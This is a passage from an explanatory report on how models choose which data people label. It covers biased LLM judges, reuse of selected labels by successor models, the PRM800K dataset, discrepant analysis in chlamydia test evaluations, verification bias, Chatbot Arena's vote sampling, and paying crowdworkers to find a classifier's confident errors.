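Selection can make a shared bias worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen even if a developer has first checked the judge against people. Suppose a judge favors longer answers by 10 percentage points too much on coding questions and 10 points too little on casual ones. In a check with equal numbers of each, the errors cancel and the judge looks unbiased. If the selecting model then takes 80% of its pairs from coding questions, the labels will favor length by 6 points too much on average, however many the judge provides.

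The researchers tested several ways of choosing pairs on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. An LLM judge labeled 256 to 1,024 selected pairs, and a small set of human judgments supplemented these labels. The table shows averages over 17 judges and 15 budget combinations. Regret measures how far behavior based on the learned scores would depart from behavior based on a reference model of human preferences, so lower is better.

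| How the pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Correct predictions of human choices |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Most information about the scores | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Most information, allowing for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Choosing what to label by entropy worked worse than choosing at random, and even worse than collecting no new labels. Two other methods that let a model choose cut regret by about half or more compared with random choice. The problem is therefore choosing by raw uncertainty, and letting a model choose can still help. But the methods differed very little in how well they predicted human choices, and the regret figures depend on the reference model being right.

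Du and colleagues do not isolate why entropy failed, but their mathematics suggests a reason that has nothing to do with disagreement. With a single feature, the information in one label is

p × (1 − p) × (difference between the answers)²

where p is the predicted chance that the judge prefers the first answer. Two nearly identical answers, with a difference of 0.1, have p close to 0.5 and maximum entropy, but their label contributes only 0.0025. Two answers with a difference of 2 and p = 0.8 contribute 0.64, about 250 times as much. Entropy ignores the last part of the formula, so it can fill a budget with pairs that barely differ.

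The best method in the table estimates the judge's bias separately and avoids pairs where bias and real preference would look the same. It first learned from 8,575 comparisons labeled by both humans and the judge. The budgets exclude these comparisons, so a developer starting from nothing would have to pay for them as well. In simulations with too little of this earlier data, allowing for bias gave worse results than ignoring it.

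### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies had several people judge the same preference pairs and then compared uncertain pairs with random ones. A developer could do this with 1,000 random pairs, 1,000 pairs with the highest entropy and 1,000 pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. Seven people would judge each pair independently, without knowing how it was chosen. The developer would then train two reward models on each set, one using a single judgment per pair and the other using the majority judgment of the seven people. All six models would be tested on a separate random sample of human judgments.

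If random label errors are the main problem, collecting seven judgments per pair instead of one should help the uncertain sets much more than the random set. If the pairs are too hard for the reward model, extra judgments will make little difference, but a larger one should do better. Neither test would detect a bias that all seven people share, so the developer would also need experts to examine a few hundred pairs slowly, with a way to verify facts and calculations.

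The comparison also needs a set of 7,000 random pairs with one judgment each, which the same money could buy. Even if uncertain pairs teach a reward model more than random pairs when seven people judge each one, the model could learn more from the 7,000 random pairs than from the uncertain ones.

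## Can labels chosen by one model train another?

A hospital that pays radiologists for labels will want to use them for years, but the model that chose the cases may be out of date within months. Some projects change models even sooner, because they select cases with a small, fast model or collect labels before deciding what to train. One model then chooses which cases people label, and a different model, the successor, is trained on the labels.

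Van Tulder and Loog call a selection reusable if the successor does at least as well when trained on it as when trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples. This is a modest requirement, since the successor might have done even better with examples it chose itself.

### What one model leaves out for another

Van Tulder and Loog illustrate the problem with points that lie on a line in four groups.

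| Group, from the left | Share of the data | True label | Prediction at the best single threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | positive | negative |
| 2 | 49% | negative | negative |
| 3 | 49% | positive | positive |
| 4 | 1% | negative | positive |

Suppose the selecting model can place only one threshold. The best place is between the two large groups, even though this misclassifies the two small outer groups. The model therefore requests most of its labels near the middle, where they help it place the threshold precisely, and few from the outer groups. A more flexible successor could classify all four groups correctly, but only if it also has labels from the outer groups. A random sample of 200 points would include about two from each outer group.

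In Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example, the selecting model's own choices led it to a poor threshold. Here it finds the best threshold available to it, so nobody would notice a problem until they trained a more capable model on the same labels. When van Tulder and Loog ran the experiment, the more flexible second model learned more from labels on randomly chosen examples than from labels on examples the first model selected, especially when there were few labels. They used importance weighting, but it did not eliminate the difference.

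They also looked for conditions that would guarantee reusability on any dataset. The selecting model must be able to represent every solution that the successor can, and the successor must be able to represent the selecting model's best solution. Meeting both conditions still doesn't guarantee reusability when labels are limited. Projects that use a small model to choose labels for a large one usually break the first condition.

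But a selection can be useful without a guarantee. Van Tulder and Loog paired a linear selecting model with six kinds of successor on four public datasets, and the results were mixed. For two successors on a handwriting dataset, uncertainty sampling did much worse than random sampling, while importance-weighted selection helped one and made little difference to the other. In other cases, importance-weighted selection also did worse than random sampling. Tomanek and Morik had earlier tested the hypothesis that similar models can share labels, but could not confirm it.

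### Transfer between text classifiers

In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) measured how often reuse fails. They trained three text classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which uses word counts, and two neural networks, a CNN and an LSTM, which use word sequences. Each model chose texts to be labeled for training itself and the other two. The table shows accuracy at telling subjective statements from objective ones, with about 1,600 labels and selection by entropy.

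| Model in training | Random labels | SVM chose | CNN chose | LSTM chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 87.5% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| CNN | 87.9% | 87.6% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| LSTM | 86.7% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 87.6% |

The LSTM gained almost a point when it trained on examples it had chosen for labeling and lost almost a point when the CNN had chosen them. Across four text collections, two labeling budgets and three selection methods, models beat random sampling in 60.9% of comparisons when they chose their own examples, but in only 37.5% when another model chose them.

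The published figures also show that the differences were usually small. Under entropy selection, labels chosen by another model lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points compared with random labels, while a model's own choices raised it by 0.3. The LSTM did worst with labels chosen by other models, beating random sampling with only two of 16 sets, compared with 18 of 32 for the SVM and CNN together.

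Some cases were much worse. When a committee of LSTMs chose product reviews by disagreement, the CNN scored 65.2% instead of 74.1%. The LSTM also did worse when trained on those reviews than on random ones, so they were a poor selection even for the kind of model that chose them.

Reuse worked better when the task was to find the names of people, places and organizations in sentences. Successors trained on data chosen by uncertainty sampling beat those trained on random samples in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other. This is probably because most words are not names, so sentences with names the first model was unsure about help any model. If so, data skewed toward rare cases should be safer to reuse than data skewed toward one model's decision boundary.

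### Why other studies found less harm

Prabhu and colleagues' selecting model picked a large share of the support vectors of an SVM, a different kind of classifier, which seems to contradict this. But they had trained the SVM on features learned by a model of the same type as the selecting model. Both therefore used similar representations of the texts, which makes it less surprising that the same cases mattered for both. Lowell and colleagues' SVM used word counts, which the neural networks did not.

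Prabhu and colleagues also tested reuse more directly by training a larger language model, ULMFiT, on texts that a small model had chosen. ULMFiT reached 97.1% accuracy when trained on a selected tenth of a collection of Yelp reviews, compared with 97.8% when trained on the whole collection. This shows that the selection did little harm, but a random tenth might have done as well. The selected tenth contained 56,000 reviews, while Lowell and colleagues' largest text-classification sets had about 1,700 labels. Gaps in the selection should matter less in a large set, because even the kinds of text that the small model rarely chooses get some labels.

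*On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) helps to reconcile the results. The researchers tested transfer among three pretrained language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with up to 1,500 labels. Each row of the table covers 24 combinations of dataset, selecting model and successor. The entries show how many combinations did significantly better than random sampling, showed no clear difference, or did significantly worse.

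| How the model chose | Over the whole run | After the first 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy | 10 better, 3 unclear, 11 worse | 19 better, 2 unclear, 3 worse |
| Most varied cases | 10 better, 10 unclear, 4 worse | 16 better, 6 unclear, 2 worse |
| Uncertain and varied cases | 20 better, 2 unclear, 2 worse | 21 better, 3 unclear, 0 worse |

Transfer tended to work better when the successor would have picked similar cases in a similar order, though the correlation was weak (between −0.11 and −0.38, depending on the dataset). The researchers suspect that entropy selection concentrates on one part of the boundary at a time, and that different models start with different parts. After enough rounds, the models have covered much the same boundary. A method that also selects for variety covers more of it from the start.

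The number of labels cannot fully explain the difference, because the two studies used overlapping numbers of labels on the same collection of questions sorted by topic. On that collection, successor models in Lowell and colleagues' study beat random sampling in only eight of 32 comparisons, while those in Jelenić and colleagues' study did so in 16 of 18 after the first 500 labels. Pretraining probably accounts for much of the difference, since models that start with similar knowledge of language should find similar questions difficult. The studies also scored success differently, so the comparison is rough.

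Data may not transfer at all between models that differ more. Chemists train models to predict the forces between atoms, using the results of computationally intensive quantum calculations as labels. *Transferability of datasets between Machine-Learning Interaction Potentials* (2024) found little prospect of transferring such data between conventional types of model. The prospects were better for a newer type called MACE, partly because it needs so little data.

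A project can try to prevent the problem when it chooses which cases to label. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) favored cases with combinations of features missing from the labeled set. On six small datasets, uncertainty sampling weighted toward such cases gave the best result six times, and a committee of three different kinds of classifier did so seven times. A project that does not know which model will later be trained on its labels could therefore let several kinds of model choose the cases.

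A project can also repair a skewed set afterward by adding machine labels. In *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning*, Tsvigun, Shelmanov and colleagues (2022) used a small model to select cases and trained a larger, related model on the resulting human labels. The larger model then labeled the rest of the pool. After a filter removed doubtful labels, the successor learned from both the human and the machine labels. The researchers report that this preserves the benefit of active learning for other types of successor. However, where people labeled few cases, the machine labels are guesses from a model that had few human labels of such cases to learn from.

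### PRM800K

The best-documented example in human feedback is PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 labels that OpenAI collected for mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used it to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. An outcome reward model learns only whether the whole solution is right.

After a small first phase, OpenAI collected about 95% of the labels in ten rounds:

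1. A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem.
2. A program compared the final answers with the known ones and picked out the wrong solutions.
3. The current reward model ranked the wrong solutions, and OpenAI sent the highest-scoring ones to labelers.
4. The labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one.
5. OpenAI retrained the reward model on all the labels so far.

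A wrong solution was more likely to reach the labelers if the reward model was confident that it was right, so although a model chose the cases, this was not strictly uncertainty sampling. Because these solutions did not match the answer key, the reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each, apart from occasional grading errors. Developers have no such key for most questions about which of two answers people prefer.

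The procedure changed the data a great deal.

| | First phase | Ten rounds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Most solutions in PRM800K are wrong, but most of the steps are right, because a wrong solution often begins with several good steps. Lightman and colleagues write that it would be "problematic" to train an outcome reward model on these solutions alone, because active learning had skewed the set heavily toward wrong answers. Instead, they trained their outcome reward model on 100 random solutions per problem. Training on a mix of PRM800K and random solutions gave no better results than training on random solutions alone.

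PRM800K may pose a problem beyond its low share of right answers. Wrong solutions entered the dataset because an earlier reward model scored them highly. An outcome model trained on them could learn to treat a persuasive solution as a sign of error. A model trained on labels for individual steps runs less of this risk, because those labels show where each solution went wrong.

### The 2.6-fold estimate

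OpenAI could not afford to have people label a second, randomly chosen set of solutions, so it estimated the benefit of selection in a simulation. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. For each training set, 80% of the selected solutions were the highest-scoring wrong ones, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The large reward model trained on PRM800K then labeled them in place of people. The researchers compared how quickly performance rose with the amount of data and estimated that selection was about 2.6 times as efficient as random choice.

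The estimate does not apply directly to PRM800K, because that human-labeled dataset had no fixed 20% share for other solutions and OpenAI retrained its selecting model between rounds. When the researchers tried retraining the selecting model in the simulation, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. The largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because it took up a fifth of the pool and left little variety.

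The simulation is also weak evidence about reuse, because the selecting model and the models trained on its choices were the same small size and came from the same family. We can't tell from their 2.6-fold gain whether a different kind of reward model would benefit from the same choices.

### What later projects found in PRM800K

*Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) reports that developers increasingly generate step labels automatically because human ones are so expensive. The expense has also led researchers to keep reusing PRM800K with newer models.

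Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, connect its large share of correct steps to a common fault. Process reward models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One that they examined recognized 95% of right steps but only 31% of wrong ones. This matters when a developer generates many solutions and uses a reward model to pick one. If a share p of the solutions are right, and the reward model accepts all of those and a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of picking a right solution approaches

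p / (p + (1 − p) × α)

With p at 30% and α at 50%, this is about 46%, however many solutions the developer generates.

The model's choice of solutions probably did not cause the surplus of correct steps. Labelers stopped at the first error, so each wrong solution in the ten rounds supplied at most one wrong step. Random selection would have included more right solutions, which supply no wrong steps, so it could have made the surplus larger.

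Agrawal and colleagues reduced the fault without new human labels. They found about 26,000 pairs of right and wrong steps that continued the same partial solution, and trained a reward model to score the right step higher. They then added pairs in which the wrong step was a later step of the same solution that came too early, bringing the total to about 220,000. On one benchmark, the share of wrong steps that the reward model accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. The method also introduced harder pairs gradually, so the improvement did not come from the new pairs alone.

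In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained both process and outcome reward models on PRM800K. Among the models that output a score directly, the process model did better at mathematics. The two performed equally well on questions from 14 subjects, with solutions that nobody had selected for being persuasive. We would expect this pattern if PRM800K had put the outcome model at a disadvantage. But a language model had supplied the step labels for the other subjects, and Lee and colleagues say that errors in such labels and longer solutions both cause problems for process models.

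PRM800K is also dated because all its solutions came from one generation of language model. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) studied long solutions in which a model notices and corrects its mistakes. The paper gives the difference between these solutions and those in earlier datasets as a key reason why reward models trained on the earlier data did worse. Selecting randomly from the old solutions would not have helped. But old answers can still be useful. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), labels on weaker models' answers improved reward models built on stronger models.

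### Keeping preference data for the next model

If a reward model confidently predicts that people prefer longer answers, uncertainty sampling will skip most pairs of a long answer and a short one. As in van Tulder and Loog's four-group problem, a newer reward model might be able to learn that people reject long answers with factual errors, but the old labels will include few examples.

The results for pretrained text classifiers suggest that the risk is lower when a developer has thousands of judgments and builds the new reward model from a similar language model. The risk is higher if the developer changes the type of reward model or the training method, since judgments that work well for DPO may still produce a poor reward model.

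A developer can prepare for a new reward model by choosing a fifth of the pairs at random, or 2,000 out of 10,000, and letting the current model select the rest. When the new model arrives, the developer can train one copy of it on the random pairs and another on 2,000 of the selected pairs, then test both on judgments of new, randomly chosen pairs. If the copy trained on the selected pairs does worse, the new model needs labels for pairs that the old one did not choose.

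Saving judgments in as much detail as possible also helps. Agrawal and colleagues could form new pairs because OpenAI had published a label for each step. A developer who asks people to rate several answers to a prompt can later compare any two of them, which is impossible if the record contains only the winner of each pair.

Some automatic labels become outdated sooner than human ones. A common way to label a step in a solution is to have a language model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), which uses an ensemble's uncertainty to choose which solutions to label, notes that such labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. A stronger model may reach the right answer from a step where a weaker one failed, so the developer would have to repeat the estimate with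 the stronger model.

Finally, the developer should keep the prompts and answers that nobody labeled. The developer can then search this pool for pairs of answers on which a new reward model is uncertain and the old one was not, and have people judge those first.

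## Can labels chosen by disagreement measure accuracy?

Teams that pay for labels usually want to measure their model's accuracy as well as improve it. Checking only the cases on which two models disagree costs less than checking every case, but it can overstate accuracy. Clinical laboratories used this method in the 1990s to evaluate new tests for chlamydia, a common bacterial infection that can cause infertility. It tended to make the new tests look better than they were, because errors shared by both tests were never checked.

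### Retesting only the disagreements

Laboratories traditionally detected chlamydia by growing the bacteria in cell culture. Culture very rarely finds chlamydia in an uninfected person, but it misses some real infections. The new tests, many of which copied and detected the bacteria's DNA, could find infections that culture missed. Comparisons with culture counted these as false alarms, so the new tests looked worse than they were. As an example of how much errors in the reference test can matter, *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that detects 98% of cases but appears to detect only 67.1% because the reference test is often wrong.

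Laboratories tried to solve the problem with discrepant analysis, which uses a third test to settle disagreements. Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, illustrate it with 324 specimens from two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test in this study detected chlamydia antigens, which are molecules that antibodies recognize, and the third test was PCR, which detects DNA. The method has four steps:

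1. Run the new test and culture on every specimen.
2. Run the third test only on specimens where the two results differ. Here there were ten.
3. Where the third test contradicts culture, replace the culture result.
4. Recalculate the new test's accuracy from the revised table.

PCR found chlamydia in four of the seven specimens that were positive only on the new test, and in two of the three that were positive only on culture. The table shows the counts before and after the revision.

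| | Reference positive | Reference negative |
|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 20 → 24 | 7 → 3 |
| New test negative | 3 → 2 | 294 → 295 |

Sensitivity is the share of infected specimens that test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected specimens that test negative. The revision raised the new test's sensitivity from 87.0% (20 of 23) to 92.3% (24 of 26) and its specificity from 97.7% to 99.0%.

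Discrepant analysis assumes that the 294 specimens negative on both tests came from uninfected people. This study also had PCR results for those specimens, and two were positive. Adding these two infections lowers the sensitivity to 85.7% (24 of 28). Alonzo and Pepe prefer to count a specimen as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever the new test shows. That rule adds one more infection that the new test missed, which lowers the sensitivity to 82.8% (24 of 29).

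With only 29 infections, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 65% to 92%. But all these estimates use the same specimens, so the gap between 92.3% and 82.8% comes entirely from how the researchers defined an infection and which specimens they checked.

Two specimens out of 294 made a large difference because infections were rare. If nine of the 294 (about 3%) had been positive, sensitivity would have dropped to 66.7%. Specificity would have stayed at about 98% even if half of the 294 had been positive.

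### Why the figures can only rise

Discrepant analysis can turn disagreements into agreements but not the reverse, so the new test's apparent accuracy can only rise or stay the same.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives a hypothetical example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A new test and an old one agree on 211 of 220 people. A perfect third test, given only to the nine people on whom they disagree, shows that the new test was right about eight of them. The table, calculated from the FDA's counts, compares these results with what giving everyone the perfect test would have shown.

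| New test's performance | Judged against the old test | After discrepant analysis | Everyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Correct or in agreement | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |

Both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 people on whom they agreed, missing the disease in six and wrongly finding it in one. The third test was perfect, but nobody used it on those seven.

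The revised sensitivity is further from the true value than the original, while the revised specificity is closer. So the rise in the figures does not by itself show that they have become less accurate, nor is it evidence that the new test is good. The FDA points out that settling the disagreements by flipping a coin would also raise the apparent agreement, in this example from 95.9% to about 98% on average.

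### A dispute about the size of the bias

Laboratories had used discrepant analysis since at least 1984, but according to Alonzo and Pepe, criticism began only with Hadgu's *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996). Hadgu argued that the method overstated the sensitivity and specificity of DNA tests for chlamydia, and would do so even if the third test were perfect.

Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, found that the bias was usually upward and that its size depended on the accuracy of all three tests and the share of specimens that were infected. That share especially affected estimates of sensitivity when few specimens were infected, because even a handful of false alarms shared by both tests is then large compared with the number of real infections.

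Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that culture also gave biased answers, so critics had to show that discrepant analysis was worse. Green and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared the two under conditions meant to resemble real evaluations of DNA tests for chlamydia. Discrepant analysis biased specificity estimates only slightly, and generally less than culture alone did. For sensitivity, the comparison depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

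An example shows why such a small difference matters. Suppose 500 of 10,000 people have chlamydia. Culture detects 80% of the infections. The new test detects 90% and is falsely positive for 1% of uninfected people. The two tests' errors are independent. As in the version Green and colleagues studied, the laboratory retests only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture, and the retest is always right.

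| Estimated sensitivity of the new test (true value 90%) | Culture gives no false alarms | Culture gives false alarms for 0.5% of uninfected people |
|---|---|---|
| Judged against culture | 90.0% | 80.6% |
| After discrepant analysis | 91.8% | 83.8% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.5% among 9,500 uninfected people produces about 47 false positives. The new test correctly calls nearly all of these people negative, but the laboratory counts each of those results as a missed infection. Retesting everyone on whom the two tests disagree, in either direction, would remove these errors and bring the estimate back to 91.8%. That would still be too high, because retesting would not find the ten infections that both tests missed.

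In this example discrepant analysis does little harm and sometimes helps, but that depends on the two tests making their mistakes independently. Suppose some infections involve so few bacteria that both tests often miss them, and the new test finds only half of the 100 infections that culture misses. Its true sensitivity is then 82%. If culture gives no false positives, discrepant analysis gives an estimate of 91.1%, about nine points too high, and comparison with culture alone gives 90%.

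Hawkins and colleagues consider the assumption of independent errors highly questionable in most cases. They also caution both sides against sweeping claims, since either the original or the resolved figures can be closer to the truth. On balance, the defenders had a reasonable case for specificity but a weak one for sensitivity, which hidden infections affect most.

Alonzo and Pepe were also particularly concerned about a third test that makes the same kinds of mistake as the new one. This risk arose in practice. *Screening Tests To Detect Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* (2002), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes evaluations in which the manufacturer supplied a third test that copied DNA by the same method as the product under evaluation and differed only in the stretch of DNA it looked for.

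### What changed in clinical practice

The FDA's advisory panels met to discuss the question in February 1998. The agency rejected discrepant analysis as a way to estimate sensitivity and specificity in its draft guidance in 2003 and again in its final guidance in 2007, where it called the method "just a more complicated wrong solution". The guidance describes how the agency thinks companies should report their results, but it is not legally binding.

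The FDA recommends that a company publish the original table with its results unchanged. A company that retests disagreements with a third test can report those results separately. If it wants to estimate sensitivity and specificity, the third test must be the best available way to establish who has the disease, and the company must also use it on at least some of the people for whom the first two tests agreed.

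By 2002, according to the CDC, most evaluations of chlamydia and gonorrhea tests had used discrepant analysis. The agency based its summary of test performance on recent studies that had not used it, and the DNA tests still performed better in those studies. In one comparison that used PCR as the reference, a DNA test called LCR detected 85.5% of infections in cervical swabs, compared with 74.7% for culture. PCR's results did not depend on LCR's, but both tests copy DNA, so shared errors could still make LCR look more accurate than it was.

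So discrepant analysis had made the published percentages unreliable, though it had not misled laboratories about which kind of test was more sensitive. The percentages matter to a patient with a negative result, because a test with a sensitivity of 92.3% misses about one infection in 13, while a test with a sensitivity of 82.8% misses more than one in six.

The practice continues. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) compared two commercial DNA tests in Chinese hospitals and used DNA sequencing to settle disagreements. For chlamydia in urine, sequencing supported the Xpert test on only three of 11 disputed samples, but the paper reports a sensitivity of 100% after discrepant resolution. That figure cannot account for infections that both tests missed. A 2019 systematic review, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, warned that estimates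 for vaginal swabs might be too high for this reason.

### Verification bias and how to correct it

Discrepant analysis is a special case of verification bias, which arises when a test result affects who gets a definitive diagnosis. For example, doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after a positive scan than after a negative one. A study that includes only patients who had a biopsy will therefore contain too few of the cases that the scan missed.

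Suppose 1,000 patients have a scan and 100 of them have cancer. The scan is positive for 80 of those 100, and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy everyone with a positive scan and a random tenth of those with a negative one.

| | Positive scan | Negative scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 170 | 830 |
| Biopsies | 170 | 83 |
| Cancers found, on average | 80 | 2 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 80 | 20 |

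Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to detect 80 of 82 cancers, or 97.6%. Its specificity seems to be only 47%, because most of the healthy patients in this group had a biopsy after a false alarm. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It estimates the disease rate separately for each test result and applies that rate to everyone with that result. Here, that gives the correct sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%.

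The calculation is a form of importance weighting, and it needs some biopsies after negative scans. It also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy were as likely to be ill as those who did not. If doctors mostly biopsied patients with worrying symptoms, the corrected figures would exaggerate the number of missed cancers. Researchers can adjust for recorded symptoms, but not for suspicions that doctors didn't record.

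Hawkins and colleagues apply the same idea to two tests that disagree. In their hypothetical example, 3,000 people take both tests, and 200 people from each of the four combinations of results then take a perfectly accurate third test.

| New test | Old test | People | Retested | Diseased among those retested | Estimated diseased in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 200 | 190 | 1,710 |
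| Positive | Negative | 600 | 200 | 80 | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 200 | 30 | 60 |

The new test is positive for an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 diseased people, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Its estimated sensitivity would have been 90% if judged against the old test alone, and 98.6% under discrepant analysis. The laboratory needed 800 perfect tests for the 95.6% estimate. Hawkins and colleagues calculate that it would have needed about 1,450 for the same precision without the old test's results. Focusing on disagreements can therefore reduce the number of perfect tests needed, as long as the laboratory also checks some agreements.

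Retesting only a sample of the specimens that were negative on both tests saves less work when the disease is rare. Suppose the laboratory in Alonzo and Pepe's chlamydia example had retested only 29 of the 294 such specimens. About 81% of the time, it would have found neither of the two infections that both tests had missed, and it would have estimated the sensitivity at 88.9%. If it had found one, that specimen would have counted as about ten, and the estimate would have been about 65%. In its 2003 draft, the FDA warned that a laboratory might need to retest so many people that giving everyone the best test would be simpler.

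### Reviewing disagreements between a reward model and an LLM judge

The same problem should arise if developers measure a reward model's accuracy by having people label only the preference pairs on which it disagrees with an LLM judge. This is an inference from the clinical tests above, but the arithmetic is the same.

Suppose a reward model and an LLM judge each choose the better answer in 10,000 preference pairs. They agree on 8,000 pairs. People review the other 2,000 and side with the reward model on 1,200. People would have agreed with only three-quarters of the 8,000 shared choices, but the developer assumes that all of them are right.

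| Agreement with people | If every shared choice is right | If three-quarters are right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 92% | 72% |
| LLM judge | 88% | 68% |

The review correctly shows that the reward model is better and by how many percentage points, because the shared choices add the same amount to both scores. It cannot show how good either one is, or how much better the reward model is in relative terms. The reward model makes a third fewer errors than the judge in the middle column, but only an eighth fewer in the right-hand column.

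A review like this can therefore be used to choose between two models on a particular set of pairs, but not to decide whether a reward model is good enough to train on or whether an LLM judge can replace people.

Reward models and LLM judges may share errors more often than chlamydia tests do. Both can favor long or formal answers, and developers sometimes train the reward model on labels from an LLM judge. The two would then agree on many pairs of answers where people would choose differently. Using another language model to settle the disagreements would make matters worse if it had the same biases, as would a third chlamydia test that copies DNA in the same way as the new one.

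Human labels are an imperfect reference too. In the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues studied, people were more likely to disagree with each other when classifiers disagreed. If reviewers were so unsure about the 2,000 disputed pairs that they effectively chose at random, the developer would still report about 90% agreement for both models.

The developer can fix most of this by also sending people a random sample of the pairs on which the models agree. If people endorse the shared choice in 225 of 300 such pairs, the estimate for the reward model is

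(0.75 × 8,000 + 1,200) / 10,000 = 72%

with a margin of error of about four points. Reviewers should see the agreed and disputed pairs mixed together, without knowing what either model chose, so that they judge both kinds in the same way. This sample can be much smaller than a chlamydia laboratory would need, because wrong choices between two ordinary answers are common. It would say little about a dangerous kind of answer that appears once in 5,000 pairs.

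### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to the site to choose between two anonymous answers to a prompt. Chiang and colleagues, who built the site, published a rule in 2024 that lets a program decide which models to compare. The chance of choosing a particular pair of models is proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where V is the estimated variance of the votes for that pair and n is the number of votes it already has. The formula measures how much one more vote should reduce the uncertainty about the pair. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 30 times as likely to be chosen next as one with 1,000.

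Chatbot Arena gives every pair of models some chance of selection, and importance weighting stops the most frequently chosen pairs from dominating the ranking. Analysts can therefore keep all the votes, whereas Galaxy Zoo marked the galaxies its model chose so that users could remove them. But the weights correct only for how the models are chosen. Visitors write the prompts, and weighting the pairs can't make those prompts typical of how other people use language models.

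The Leaderboard Illusion, a 2025 critique by Singh and colleagues, found problems that this correction does not address. Models from a few large companies appeared in a disproportionate share of comparisons, which gave those companies more data to learn from. Some companies also tested many private versions of a model and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed several of its findings.

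Weighting the votes can correct for a model appearing in them too often, but not for a company publishing only its best score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance moves each measured score up or down by a typical 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average, even if the site has weighted every vote correctly. The site could remove that advantage by publishing all ten scores, or by collecting new votes for the winning version and discarding the old ones.

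## What happens to errors the model is confident about?

Uncertainty sampling asks people to label the examples the model is least sure about, so errors the model is confident about can remain uncorrected after every round of labeling. Discrepant analysis similarly misses errors that two tests share, because it rechecks only the samples on which the tests disagree.

A moderation model that has learned to recognize hate speech by its slurs might give a hateful post without a slur a 2% chance of being hateful, an entropy of 0.14 bits. A post with a 40% chance has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so it is sent for labeling sooner. If the pool contains more doubtful posts than the budget covers, nobody labels the post without a slur, and its score will change only if labels on other posts shift it. Dasgupta and Hsu's learner settled on the worse boundary for this reason.

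Some confident errors are harmless to training. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 posts a 2% chance of being hateful, about 20 of them will be hateful. If those 20 have nothing in common, labeling them would improve the model little. But they might all use the same coded insult, which the model misses almost every time. The model could be equally well calibrated in both cases.

### Paying people to find the errors

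Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), paid people to look for errors like these. They studied two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, that kept advertisements off unsuitable web pages. Hate speech appears on fewer than one page in 1,000. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had passed, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that it had flagged.

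In the first version, workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk earned a cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. Other people decided what the pages really contained. The researchers then changed the design to fix three problems:

- Workers had to wait minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers showed them the classifier's answer immediately.
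- Workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers made missed hate speech a separate task.
- The same bonus for every error gave workers no reason to look for serious ones. The final bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

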